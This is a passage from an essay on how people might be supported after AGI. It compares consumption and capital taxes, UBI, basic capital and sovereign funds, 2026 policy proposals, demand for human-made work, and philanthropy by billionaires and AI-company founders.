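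The damage also depends on how much of the money recipients save. If they saved 60 percent of it, as the owners do, the tax would not slow growth. Few people with nothing else to live on could save that much, but payments well above the floor would make it easier.

Trammell describes how a flat tax on consumption, paid out equally to everyone, avoids the problem in this kind of economy. Suppose a 100 percent consumption tax doubles the price of everything. Owners still save 60 percent of their income, and the 40 percent they spend buys half as much. That frees 20 percent of output for everyone else, the same share as under the capital tax. But growth stays at 20 percent, because the tax cuts the owners' consumption without reducing their investment. After 20 years, the annual payout is 7.7 times the economy's starting annual output, compared with 2.7 times under the capital tax.

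This works only if owners believe the rate will stay the same. If they expect it to fall, they will delay spending. A flat consumption tax also leaves the machines with their existing owners. Trammell still favours a steeply progressive tax on capital, partly because ownership brings power as well as income. A government that also wanted to spread that power would have to accept some loss of growth.

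### Capital that leaves

A country that unilaterally taxes capital may lose it. Trammell gives the example of an investor with $100 in each of two countries. One country raises its tax, and the investor then reinvests all earnings in the other. If capital earns 5 percent a year, the low-tax country takes more than eight years to have twice as much capital as the high-tax country. If capital earns 100 percent, the investor has $200 to reinvest after one year, which brings the low-tax country to $300 while the high-tax country stays at $100.

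Capital can leave a country even faster when it wears out quickly. Computer chips for AI lose about 30 percent of their value a year, so a country where nobody replaced them would lose half the value of its stock in two years. Capital would also have fewer reasons to stay. Factories now need to be near workers, but robots could run them almost anywhere, perhaps even in international waters or in space, outside every country's tax jurisdiction.

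Governments could prevent this by agreeing on a common tax, but each would be tempted to undercut the others. Today they can pressure a tax haven fairly easily. In 2010, the United States got Switzerland to abandon banking secrecy by threatening foreign banks with a 30 percent tax on payments from America. Such threats work because tax havens are small. Trammell points out that a haven that attracted most of the world's new machines might outgrow all other countries combined and threaten anyone who tried to punish it. AI could make cheating easier to detect and threats more believable, but Trammell calls this a "tenuous hope".

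Some taxes need less international cooperation. People are more attached to where they live than to where their investments are, so a consumption tax on residents is harder to escape than a tax on local factories. Growiec and colleagues mention a plan to tax companies according to their sales in a country. A company would gain nothing under this plan by moving its robots abroad. A country with many rich residents or customers could raise money with these taxes without a treaty. A poor country with few of either could not, which matters for people who live far from the owners of capital.

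### Taxing capital while people still work

Owners can avoid even a worldwide tax on capital by saving less. The economist Brian Albrecht (2026) argues in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that this makes capital taxes a bad deal for workers until labour's share of income has disappeared.

Suppose savers would rather spend their money than accept less than a certain return after tax. When the government taxes capital income, savers invest less until machines are scarce enough to earn that return again. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, and their wages fall. The more easily machines can replace people, the more firms cut back on machines when machines become more expensive.

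A capital tax can lower wages by more than workers gain from the revenue. If capital's share of income is fixed at 40 percent and savers respond as Albrecht describes, a 20 percent tax on capital income lowers wages by 14 percent in the long run. Even if workers receive all the revenue, they end up about 2 percent worse off than without the tax. If capital's share is 70 percent, wages fall by 41 percent and workers lose about 13 percent overall. Albrecht sees a contradiction in Trammell's position, because the argument that inequality will explode requires capital to accumulate very readily, but a capital tax hurts owners only if capital does not respond much.

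The wage losses fall on people who still have jobs, while those who have already lost theirs receive the full payment with no loss to offset it. Capital taxes could therefore set the employed against the unemployed during the transition, even if neither group owns capital. This conflict would fade once almost nobody lives on wages.

Albrecht doubts that labour's share will fall to zero. For that to happen, either machines must replace people perfectly at everything, or capital must keep growing faster than the workforce forever. The second requires the return on new machines to stay high enough to cover wear and persuade impatient savers to keep investing, no matter how many machines there are. In the growth formula, sA has to exceed the depreciation rate, d. Albrecht thinks AI hardware could plausibly lose 30 percent of its value a year, mostly because better models replace it. With d at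 0.3 instead of 0.1, the example economy does not grow, even without a tax.

That probably overstates the obstacle. A chip becomes obsolete because the same money now buys a better one, and this progress also raises A. Still, capital's share might settle at about 70 percent. Governments could then keep taxing wages, which could raise up to 26 percent of output by Korinek and Lockwood's formula, with ε again at 0.5.

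These objections apply much less to taxes on consumption or land, and Albrecht accepts that governments could still use both. This supports the order Korinek and Lockwood propose. Governments would rely on consumption taxes as wages decline, and tax capital itself only when owners or AI systems reinvest nearly everything. Taxing land and monopoly profits makes sense throughout.

### Cash, services or ownership

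A government that has raised the money must decide what to give people. Trammell and Ho compare the main proposals by how much control each gives citizens over the capital that supports them. The table is based on their comparison.

| Scheme | What people receive | How they can influence the capital |
|---|---|---|
| UBI | Regular cash payments | They elect the politicians who tax and regulate firms |
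| Public services | Free necessities, possibly including food and housing | The same, but officials also choose what people receive |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends or public services | The state votes as a shareholder on their behalf |
| UBC | Income-earning assets of their own | They vote their own shares |
| UBC with "kill switches" | Equipment of their own, with a device to control it | They can direct it, shut it down or even destroy it |

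Ownership has a practical advantage over taxation when capital is mobile. If a company moves abroad, the fund or the individual shareholder still receives its dividends, but a government that was taxing the company to fund a UBI has to find something else to tax.

A state fund may give citizens more influence over companies than shares of their own would. Millions of small shareholders rarely act together, while a fund with a large stake can press a company to change its policies. The fund may also earn more, because some of the best investments are open only to large investors. But citizens control the fund only through their government, so it protects them less than their own shares would if the government stops responding to them.

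Under UBC, people have their own legal claim. Growiec and colleagues insist that people must not be able to sell their claims or accumulate other people's, because inequality would then return. The ban on selling makes UBC more like a UBI, since people get a regular income and a vote at shareholder meetings but no lump sum to start a business or buy a house. But income from UBC grows automatically with capital, while politicians have to keep raising a UBI and owners have a reason to lobby against each increase.

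Trammell and Ho use the kill switch as an extreme example of what control could mean. People with kill switches could turn off machines, much as workers can now strike by refusing to work. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that fitting critical infrastructure with ways to destroy it would carry immense risks if done badly.

Trammell and Ho give several reasons why the state might be right to invest for people, even though anyone with a UBI could buy shares or a family farm themselves. People who grew up living on wages may save too little. Wide ownership may protect everyone, including citizens who wouldn't have bought shares, from a few powerful owners. And the state can manage investments for millions of people more cheaply than they can separately.

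Cash is probably the simplest answer if the only concern is the income floor. Ownership becomes more attractive the less people trust future governments to keep paying.

Korinek and Lockwood favour public stakes in AI companies for a different reason. Nobody knows how far AI will advance, and the income from shares changes with the outcome. Shares pay little if progress stalls, but most people then still have jobs, and they pay a great deal if AI takes over most work, just when wage taxes stop raising enough money. To benefit, a government has to acquire the shares before their price reflects AI's success, or take them from their current owners.

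Alaska's fund pays dividends to residents, and Norway uses its fund to support public services. Growiec and colleagues report that no country has yet made a UBI permanent, but that UBI trials have generally found improvements in well-being and little reduction in work.

### Proposals by late 2026

The most ambitious proposal in the United States came from Senator Bernie Sanders in June 2026. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, paid in shares to a new public fund (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, 2026). An independent commission would run the fund and could block company decisions that harmed the public (McNeal, *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, 2026). The fund would be worth about $7 trillion and would at first pay each American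 about $1,000 a year from a 5 percent dividend. It would also help pay for housing and other public needs (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026).

The fund would have to grow to about $70 trillion to pay every American $10,000 a year at the same rate. It could reach that size if AI companies came to own much of the economy, and the payments would rise with the companies' value.

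The tax resembles the one-time levy on existing wealth that Korinek and Lockwood find very efficient in theory, since a surprise tax can't change how much owners have already saved. But Korinek and Lockwood consider such levies impractical, because owners would see them as expropriation and a government might repeat them. Investors who feared a second tax would put less money into AI companies, or put it into foreign ones.

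President Donald Trump has also shown interest in public ownership. He had already taken government stakes in Intel and IBM, and in early June he planned to meet AI companies about giving Americans equity. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism existed for giving them equity. Hale (2026) reported in *'It would make 'em rich'* that Trump was still exploring the idea on June 22.

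OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government 5 percent of the company (Abdullahi, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, July 2026). At a valuation of $850 billion, that stake would be worth $42.5 billion, or about $125 per American. A 5 percent annual dividend would pay each person about $6 a year. OpenAI would have to become more than a thousand times as valuable before this stake alone could fund an income floor in the United States.

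In June, Anthropic published a framework with different responses for three levels of unemployment: 5 percent, 10 percent and an "unprecedented" level without a number. The US rate was then 4.3 percent. For the highest level, the company listed basic income, sovereign wealth funds and ways of sharing equity. *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested funding a basic income with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher tax on capital gains. Anthropic also committed $200 million to research on AI's economic effects and on policies to deal with them. The framework makes recommendations to the government and does not oblige the company to pay anyone an income.

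By waiting for unemployment to rise, a government avoids taxing AI heavily if the job losses never come. But a capital gains tax raises money only when owners sell, and people who live on a small part of their fortune rarely need to sell. A government that waited would also have to buy or seize shares after their price had risen.

A bill in Congress would tax AI tokens and use the money for jobs if AI caused mass unemployment. It would support housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care, Osmonbekov (2026) reported on September 1 in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*. Korinek and Lockwood see a case for tying support to work only when work has benefits that people overlook, such as social contact or political stability. Otherwise they would let people choose whether to work. Tokens are also a weak tax base for a permanent programme. If Growiec and colleagues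 are right, tokens' share of income will shrink as machines take over, so the tax would raise less relative to the economy as more people came to depend on it.

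## The case that wealthy owners would pay people to work

Gifts depend on the generosity of owners and transfers depend on governments, but wages would depend on neither. If owners of capital still want things from people that they can't get from machines, people without capital have something to sell.

An employer hires a person either because that is the cheapest way to get the job done or because the buyer wants a person to do it. Most jobs today exist for the first reason, which disappears once machines do everything better and more cheaply. Buyers' preference for people could last longer.

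The human premium is the extra amount a buyer pays because a person, not a machine, did the work. Suppose a machine can do a job at cost c, the buyer values its better quality at q, and the buyer's human premium is h. Then:

most the buyer will pay a person = c − q + h

While machines are expensive or clumsy, c is high or q is negative, so people find work even if nobody cares whether a person or a machine does it. AGI pushes c toward zero and makes q at least zero. People can then earn a significant amount only where h is clearly larger than q.

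The cook in the earlier example of comparative advantage earned five cents an hour for making 50 meals. If diners will pay a dollar more for each meal because a person cooked it, the cook earns $50.05 an hour.

### People and horses

Engines replaced most working horses, and machines might replace human workers too. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, told Patel in an interview that the comparison fails if buyers value the result less when a machine replaces the person doing the work. Someone who hired a horse-drawn carriage wanted to get across town, and a car did that just as well. Imas accepts that his argument fails unless this effect is strong and holds in enough jobs.

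Horses still have some work. People pay to ride them and bet on them, even though motorbikes are faster, because they want a horse. But there are far fewer horses than in 1900, so this kind of preference can save some jobs without saving most of them.

Imas's essay *What will be scarce?* defines the "relational sector" as goods and services whose value depends partly on human involvement. The sector includes teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers, clergy, tour guides, personal chefs and tailors. Education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. But many of these people have their jobs because no machine can do the work yet, so that figure is a poor measure of the human premium.

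The essay opens with the example of Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive said that handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats had led more customers to sit and stay. Only the notes need a human, and the company was not choosing between a barista and a robot that could do everything a barista does. The example suggests that some customers like human service, but it does not show how much extra they would pay for it.

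### How automation could raise demand for people

Imas starts with farming, which employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than 2 percent now. Machines made food cheap. People could eat only so much of it, so they spent the money they saved on manufactured goods and later on services, and workers moved into those industries.

AI would repeat this on a larger scale. It would cut the price of everything that machines can make, which has the same effect as a rise in income for anyone who still has money to spend. Buyers would then spend a larger share of their budgets on goods with an income elasticity above one, meaning that spending on them rises by more than 1 percent when income rises by 1 percent. If relational goods are among these, spending would move toward human work.

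A price effect also supports paid human work. Haircuts and string quartet performances take about as much labour as they ever did, so they become more expensive relative to goods that machines make cheaply. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Imas regards it as a benefit here because the high price of a human service goes towards the wages of the person providing it.

The argument depends on rich people wanting more human work even after they have had enough of everything else. Imas explains this with the philosopher René Girard's idea of mimetic desire, which is wanting things because other people want them, and wanting them more if those people can't have them. Because this desire is comparative, no amount satisfies it. The case for paid work assumes that owners will keep finding things to buy for themselves, and that a good part of what they buy will be other people's time. If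 they run out of things to buy, the case for charity becomes stronger.

Imas claims that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of rich economies, so labour's share of income won't fall to zero, but does not predict that the share will rise or even hold steady. It is unclear whether it would be enough to support everyone.

### What people buy as they get richer

*Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2021) provides the main historical evidence. It examines how employment moved between agriculture, manufacturing and services in 39 countries after the Second World War, and estimates how much of the movement happened because people became richer and how much because relative prices changed.

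Imas quotes a finding by Comin and colleagues that rising incomes explain over 75 percent of the shift, a figure from a draft they revised in 2019. They put it at over 73 percent in a 2020 manuscript and wrote only "the bulk" in the abstract of the published paper. The percentage is a share of the within-country changes that their model predicts, and the model captures the move out of farming much better than the growth of services. Timo Boppart, using a different model of demand in an earlier study of the United States, found that incomes and prices mattered about equally. So the income effect is probably large, but estimates of its size depend on the model.

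Household data from the United States show that when an average household spends 10 percent more in total, it spends 3.7 percent more on agricultural goods, 8.3 percent more on manufactured goods and 12 percent more on services.

A small difference in this elasticity has a large effect over a long period of growth. Suppose an owner spends 20 percent of their budget on human services, and relative prices don't change. With an elasticity of 1.2, a tenfold rise in the owner's total spending raises that share to 32 percent, and a hundredfold rise takes it to 50 percent. With an elasticity of 1.04, the figure Comin and colleagues calculate for services in the Netherlands in 2000, the share reaches only 22 percent after a tenfold rise and 24 percent after a hundredfold rise. The Dutch figure is low partly because the elasticities of everything in a budget must average out to one, so a category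 that already takes up most of the budget can't grow much faster than the whole.

"Services" is also a much broader category than the relational sector, since it includes banking and broadband. *The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (Hubmer, 2018) is more relevant because it measures how much labour goes into what people buy, including labour further up the supply chain. Among 91,894 American households, richer ones spend proportionally more on labour-intensive goods and services. The share of a household's spending that goes to the wages of the workers who produce what it buys is 6 to 8 percentage points higher at the 90th percentile of income than at the 10th.

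By this measure, economic growth by itself increases demand for workers. Hubmer estimates that this offset the replacement of workers by machines until the early 1980s. Then equipment prices began falling by about 6 percent a year instead of 3 percent, and labour's share of income started to decline. AGI would presumably cut the cost of replacing workers much more quickly than that.

Trammell raised another difficulty in a comment on Imas's essay. Comparing rich and poor households at one point in time shows how people spend extra money when the same things are on sale to everyone. Economic growth also brings new things to buy, and machines may be able to make most of them.

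A more basic problem with using these studies to predict life after AGI is that nearly all the labour they count was there because no machine could do the job. For example, rich families buy a lot of university education, which is labour-intensive because it has needed lecturers. These families may want their children to learn from a person, or may just want them to learn, and spending data can't show which until a machine can teach equally well.

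### T-shirts and art prints

Experiments can separate the two motives, because the experimenter can keep the product the same and change only what people know about it.

In *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (2023), Imas and Madarász tested whether people value something more when others can't have it. They offered 118 participants a custom T-shirt and asked for the highest price each would pay. In some sessions, the experimenter first rolled a die to decide who would lose the chance to buy one. Those who could still buy were willing to pay a median of $5, compared with $2.50 in sessions where nobody was excluded. This is the doubling that Imas mentions in the essay. In a later study with an art print and 100 participants, the median rose from $4 to $6.

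A third study, with 446 participants, supports the idea that envy matters. Participants offered more for the print when more people might miss out, if those people might want it at least as much as they did. When participants knew that the others wanted it less, the number missing out made no significant difference. About half the participants valued exclusion when the others wanted the print, and a fifth did the reverse.

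A factory can produce a limited edition, and a robot could too, so none of this favours human work yet. In a further experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid on art prints made by humans or by AI. When a print was the only copy instead of one of many, its value rose by 44 percent if a human had made it and by 21 percent if AI had. Imas attributes the difference to people seeing anything AI makes as reproducible, however few copies exist.

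Suppose both prints would sell for $100 in a large edition. A unique copy would then sell for $144 if a human made it and $121 if AI did, a human premium of 19 percent. In the interview with Patel, Imas said it made "no difference" to the AI print how many copies there were, which would make the premium larger. The two accounts differ on the AI print, but in both the human-made print gains more from being unique.

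Other researchers have found a premium that doesn't depend on exclusivity. One set of experiments used 28 images, half of them obscure pictures by famous artists, including Gauguin and Warhol, and half AI imitations of their styles. According to Columbia Business School, a pretest confirmed that people generally couldn't tell them apart, even when they felt sure they could. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* reports that participants still valued pictures more if they were labeled as human-made. They valued pictures less even when AI had only assisted a human artist.

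The premium for human work depends on people believing that a human did it, and they may be wrong. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) analyses a test in which 11,123 people judged whether pictures were made by humans or AI, without being told the answer, and named a favourite. People tended to love pictures they thought a human had made, but the two pictures most often chosen as favourites were made by AI.

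Where buyers mostly care about the product, the premium for human work may be too small to protect workers. Someone who needs a picture for a brochure, for example, has little reason to ask who made it. Samuel Goldberg and H. Tai Lam studied an online marketplace that began to let AI images compete with human-made ones, and found that the AI images acted as substitutes, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business.

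### From prints to nurses

These experiments are good evidence that a human premium exists for small purchases when quality is equal, but much weaker evidence about nursing or teaching. Participants had $10 or $15 to spend on a T-shirt or a print, and nobody had to choose between a human nurse and a machine that made fewer mistakes. In the formula, the experiments measure h when q is close to zero, but in medicine q could affect whether a patient survives.

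Exclusivity is also an unlikely reason to want a nurse. Parents may value a famous school partly because other children can't get in, but few patients would value a nurse more because other patients had none. For care work, Imas relies on a preference for attention, warmth and connection. That preference is plausible, but the experiments on exclusion weren't designed to measure it.

Imas told Patel, "We don't have any data." Imas would like a study that asks people what they would pay for a service that machines provide entirely, and what they would pay if a person did one part of it. Repeating this for many services would show which ones people would pay more for when a person is involved, and how fast that premium disappears as the human version becomes more expensive.

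Imas also thinks the usual examples, ballerinas and other performers, make the relational sector look smaller than it is. Machines could take over all of a doctor's work, including insurance forms and calls to drug companies, except telling patients the diagnosis and offering support. If patients would pay more to hear the diagnosis from a person, Imas would still count the doctor's whole job as part of the relational sector.

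This makes the sector wider, but it doesn't save every doctor's job. If doctors now spend a tenth of their time on these conversations and machines take over the rest, one doctor can see ten times as many patients. Nine in ten doctors would then have nothing to do, unless patients came more often or the conversations became longer. They might well become longer, because a doctor with no forms to fill in could spend fifty minutes with a frightened patient instead of five.

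The finding that people value art less even when AI only assisted the artist may also apply to doctors. Patients may feel that a doctor who reads out a machine's diagnosis hasn't done much. But few patients care who fills in the insurance forms, and some would trust the diagnosis more if it came from the machine.

Human work of this kind would also be limited to work that customers encounter directly. Patel observes that AIs running factories and research have no preference for coffee made by a human barista. They may think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in ways that people can't follow, so a human in the middle would slow the whole process. Trammell adds that one slow or careless step can lower the quality of the whole product. Firms would therefore have little use for people behind the scenes, and demand for human work would have to come from people spending money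 on themselves.

### The example of domestic servants

Rich households have employed people on a large scale before. At the 1911 census, about 1.3 million women in England and Wales worked as indoor servants, more than a quarter of all women in paid work. The pay was poor. Around 1900, an ordinary housemaid might earn less than £20 a year plus room and board, and she had little time to herself.

Live-in service declined between the wars and had almost vanished from middle-class homes by the 1950s. Shops, factories and offices offered women better wages and free evenings. Gas, electricity and household appliances also made it possible to run a home without a maid. Most employers had hired servants because coal fires and laundry took so much labour and servants were an affordable way to get it done. Footmen, employed partly to impress visitors, are a closer example of the human premium.

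AGI would strengthen one cause of this decline and reverse the other. Machines would do all the housework, so nobody would need to hire a maid for it. But workers would no longer have better jobs to leave for, and owners would be far richer than the people they might hire, as employers were in 1911. Such inequality seems to increase demand for personal services. *The Income Channel to Labor-Market Polarization* finds that the sectors that grow as Americans get richer employ many workers at the top and bottom of the skill range. It estimates that this growth raised the relative wages of both groups between 1980 and 2016, and that about a quarter of the effect came from rising income inequality.

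The history of service also suggests that pay could be low. The human premium sets the most an owner would pay for a person's work, but the owner can offer less. If a thousand people apply for one position and have no other way to earn money, the wage can fall far below what the work is worth to the owner. A UBI would help, because people who already had enough to live on could turn down a bad offer.

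Craftsmen had a similar experience to servants. Imas argues that factories displaced them because a machine-made shirt kept people warm at a tiny fraction of the price, and most households couldn't afford to choose a shirt by who had sewn it. On this view, demand for tailors returns once everyone has plenty of cheap shirts. It has returned among some of the rich, who buy handmade clothes, as well as food picked and prepared by hand.

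### If people come to prefer machines

The human premium depends on tastes, which change. People who find an AI therapist strange today may decide after a few years that it is cheaper and more patient than a human one, and available at any hour. Children who grow up with AI tutors may never see a reason for lessons to involve a human teacher.

Imas replied that people who feel a kind of moral resistance to simulated company would be more likely to find a partner and have children than those who are happy with it, so the preference for real people should survive and may even grow stronger. Patel answered that this depends on how people reproduce, and Imas conceded the point. Natural selection also takes many generations, which is too slow to help a therapist who is losing clients this year.

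A better reply may be that only some owners need to prefer human workers. If one owner in five insists on human carers and will pay a lot for them, those jobs remain.

But those owners need to know that a person is doing the work. *Beauty Is Human* cites research in which people failed to distinguish AI-made faces from photographs and AI poems from human ones. A therapist who works by text message would have trouble proving that no machine writes the replies, and would have an obvious reason to use a machine while charging human prices. Imas expects new jobs in certifying human work. People who provide services face to face can prove they are human more easily, at least until robots can pass for people.

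### Jobs that the law reserves for people

Some human jobs could survive even if no customer wanted them to. Imas points out that companies pay lawyers partly because licensing rules require them to, and partly because they need someone who is responsible for the advice and can be fired if it is wrong. Courts and parliaments likewise rely on human judges, jurors and legislators.

Trammell thinks all of this is "transitional". People have organised their politics in many ways, from hunter-gatherer bands to empires, and each time have changed what they expect a human to do. If an AI-run political system works much better than the alternatives, the societies that adopt it will probably outcompete those that don't.

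This argument is less convincing for judges and legislators if people stay in control of AI, since those offices are part of how they would keep that control. But there are very few such jobs. Licences cover many more workers and would be easier to abolish, because every customer who had to pay for an unnecessary human would have a reason to complain.

A licensing rule that forces people to hire a human they don't want also works differently from the human premium. Customers pay extra because the law requires it, and the money goes to whoever holds the licence. The rule in effect taxes legal advice or medical care to support lawyers or doctors, and it lasts only as long as a government is willing to enforce it.

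## How much the very rich give, and who receives it

If prices hold and output grows enough, owners could pay for an income floor by giving away a few percent of their income. US charitable giving already equals about 2 percent of output. Individuals, foundations, companies and estates gave $617.20 billion in 2025 (Giving USA, *charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025*), and US output is $31.8 trillion (Voronoi, *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*).

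That share has not risen as the country has become richer. Gifts from individuals peaked at 2.4 percent of disposable income in 2000 and 2005 and were 1.7 percent in 2025 (Uchida, 2026, *Key takeaways from Giving USA on 2025 philanthropy trends*).

Most other rich countries give less than the United States. UK Fundraising's *'No link between government spending and taxation on giving'* (2016) puts gifts by individuals at 1.44 percent of national output in the United States, 0.79 percent in New Zealand, 0.54 percent in Britain and 0.17 percent in Germany.

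A newer survey covers 60,443 people in 105 countries (Katanich 2026, *Europe's most charitable countries*). On average, people gave 1 percent of their income in 2025; Africans gave 1.6 percent and Europeans 0.6 percent (Charities Aid Foundation, *Donor Insights*). These figures include money handed directly to people in need. But a sample of 250 to 1,000 people per country will contain few billionaires, if any, so the survey is a poor guide to what capital owners would give.

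If the whole world gave 2 percent of its output, and all of that money went to a $10,000 floor for 8 billion people, output would have to be about 31 times today's $128 trillion to fund the floor. Reaching that level would take 13 years at 30 percent annual growth and 116 years at 3 percent. If the world gave at Germany's rate of 0.17 percent, output would have to be nearly 370 times today's.

### What reaches poor people

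Human services such as food banks received 15 percent of American donations in 2025, according to *Wise Giving Wednesday*, a column by the charity monitor Give.org. Religious organisations received 23 percent, education 14 percent and international causes 5 percent. Another 12 percent went to foundations, which had yet to pass the money on.

These categories don't show who benefits, since a church may run a soup kitchen and a university may give scholarships. Indiana University tried to estimate this from household surveys, using figures for 2005. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *31% of Donations by Individuals Benefit the Poor, Study Finds* (2007) reports that 8 percent of individuals' gifts went to charities that meet basic needs, and another 23 percent reached poor people through churches, universities and other general organisations.

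Households earning at least $1 million a year directed 22 percent of their gifts to poor people's needs, compared with 31 percent of giving overall. Less than 4 percent of their gifts went to charities for basic needs, while a quarter went to education, a quarter to health and 15 percent to the arts. The estimates are old and partly guesswork, especially for health charities, and may miss up to $8.9 billion in help for poor people abroad. Adding all of that would raise the overall share only to 34 percent.

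The table applies these shares to a world that gives away 2 percent of its output. The last row uses dollar amounts from the same study, which appear in GiveWell's *A bit more detail on individual giving* (2008).

| Part of the gifts that pays for the floor | Share of world output | Output needed if prices hold |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 2% | 31 times today's |
| 31%, the share that all households gave to help the poor | 0.62% | 101 times today's |
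| 22%, the share from households earning $1 million or more | 0.44% | 142 times today's |
| 3.8%, those households' gifts for basic needs | 0.075% | about 830 times today's |

Donors might give more to the poor if more people were poor, so the lower rows may be too pessimistic. But the 2 percent includes many gifts from people who live on wages. Households earning over $2 million gave only about 30 percent of all household donations in 2016, according to EconoFact's *Are Rich People Really Less Generous?* (2020). After AGI, nearly all donations would have to come from households like these.

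### The Giving Pledge

Bill Gates and Warren Buffett founded the Giving Pledge in 2010. Billionaires who sign it promise to give at least half of their wealth to charity, during their lives or when they die. A total of 256 individuals, couples and families had signed by 2025.

The Institute for Policy Studies' *The Giving Pledge at 15* examined how well the American signers had kept the promise. The institute, a think tank that favours higher taxes on wealth, counted each couple or family as one signer and calculated:

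share given = gifts so far / (gifts so far + current wealth)

For people who had died, it used their wealth at death and included bequests. Eight of the 22 dead signers had given at least half. Chuck Feeney, one of the 22, gave away his entire $8 billion fortune while alive.

Of the living Americans who signed the Giving Pledge in 2010, only Laura and John Arnold had given away at least half their wealth. They had given $4.76 billion and had $2.93 billion left, so they had given away 62 percent of the combined amount. Of the 57 original American signers, 32 were still billionaires. Their combined wealth had grown by 283 percent since 2010, or 166 percent after inflation, to $908 billion.

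These results make the signers look somewhat less generous than they are. The growth figure leaves out seven signers who are no longer billionaires, largely because they gave so much away. Living signers may still keep their promise at death, and estates can take years to pay out. Paul Allen, the Microsoft co-founder, died in 2018, but a $3.1 billion bequest from him counted as a 2025 gift, according to The NonProfit Times' *Giving USA*. At least one of the institute's figures for the dead signers is also wrong, since it gives their combined wealth as $59 billion for 14 of them and $43.4 billion for all 22.

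A Giving Pledge spokesperson called the study "misleading" for excluding gifts to foundations (Lake, 2026, *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge*). That objection seems mistaken, because the institute counts such gifts and the Arnolds gave mostly to their own foundation.

The original signers of the Giving Pledge have given about $206 billion. Warren Buffett alone has given more than $60 billion, which Forbes puts at 30 percent of his fortune. George Soros, who never signed, has given 76 percent of his. MacKenzie Scott has given $26 billion, but her Amazon shares have gained value faster than she has given money away.

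The institute's figures also allow a rough estimate of the share of their gains that the signers give away. The 32 billionaires would have to give another $367 billion to reach half, which by the formula above means they have given about $174 billion so far. Their wealth has grown by about $671 billion since 2010, so they have given away at most a fifth of their gains after taxes and spending. The share is lower if they made some of the gifts before the pledge.

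A fifth is more than double the 9.1 percent that owners gave under a common rule in the earlier model. If every owner gave a fifth of their income, and 22 percent of those gifts reached the poor, output would have to be 14 times today's to pay for the floor. But the original signers made up 14 percent of American billionaires in 2010. If owners with 14 percent of the world's income gave this way and the rest gave nothing, output would have to be about 100 times today's.

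### Fortunes from AI

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged a larger share, 80 percent of their stakes in the company, which went public in November 2026 at $83 a share. Together they hold about 1.69 billion shares (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*), so the pledge was worth $112 billion at the offering price. The lower figure in the title is based on an earlier, private valuation.

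The company and its employees have also made commitments. The table values all the commitments at $83 a share, using figures from *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The employee figures are based on TechCrunch estimates.

| Commitment | Value | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | $112 billion | Not legally binding. The filing describes "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent |
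| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | The fund has received its shares, but Anthropic owns the fund and has set no timetable for gifts |
| Shares pledged by employees | about $20 billion | Most employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Company match for employees | about $46 billion | Plan documents promise three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff, and one for one for newer staff |

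The total is about $248 billion, or a sixth of the company's value at the offering. Spent at once, it would pay for an income floor of $10,000 a year for everyone on Earth for about 27 hours. But if nearly all income came from capital, and a sixth of that income went to the floor, output of about four times today's would be enough to fund it.

The public benefit fund may also grow faster than the company. It started with 5 percent of the shares, and the board may add another 2 percent of the company each time the company's value rises by 50 percent above a baseline. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests that the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or "direct distributions to specific populations", such as workers harmed by AI. Such distributions would come closer to an income for people without jobs than most philanthropy does. But the board decides whether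 to add the extra shares, and Anthropic made the fund a wholly owned company instead of a charity so that it could choose freely between forms of giving.

The founders haven't decided who will receive their money or when. They could put it into foundations or donor-advised funds, accounts that let donors take a tax deduction now and choose the charities later. Nonprofits courting Anthropic's employees work on causes from global health to animal welfare, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Coefficient Giving, a funder with close ties to these donors, also supports AI safety. Donations to animal welfare and AI safety wouldn't give people an income, even if both are excellent causes.

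OpenAI's main commitment is the stake in the company held by its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. When the company restructured in October 2025, the foundation kept about 26 percent, then worth about $130 billion. This stake is a firmer commitment than a personal pledge, since a charity cannot simply return its assets to private owners. The foundation said it would first commit $25 billion to health and to making society more resilient to AI. It has wide discretion over the rest and no duty to pay for an income floor.

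Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the combined valuations of the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. That would raise American donations by 6 percent. According to AsiaOne, the historian Benjamin Soskis expects AI donors to act more urgently than earlier tycoons, but he also thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

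### Foundations that grow faster than they give

About 80 percent of what the original Giving Pledge signers donated went to private foundations. US law requires these foundations to spend about 5 percent of their assets each year, and some of their running costs count toward that. Donor-advised funds have no minimum spending requirement.

Many foundations spend more than they are required to. The median payout among foundations set up by the living original signers was 9.2 percent in 2023, and Axios' *Ranking countries by how much of their GDP is held by philanthropies* (2019) puts the average for American foundations generally at 9 percent. A foundation that pays out 9.2 percent slowly shrinks if its investments return 7 percent.

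AGI could raise returns far above any normal payout. In the growth example used earlier for capital taxes, capital earned 40 percent a year after wear, while the economy grew by 20 percent because owners spent part of their income. A foundation that paid out 5 percent of its assets in that economy would grow much faster than the economy did:

foundation's growth = return − payout = 40% − 5% = 35%

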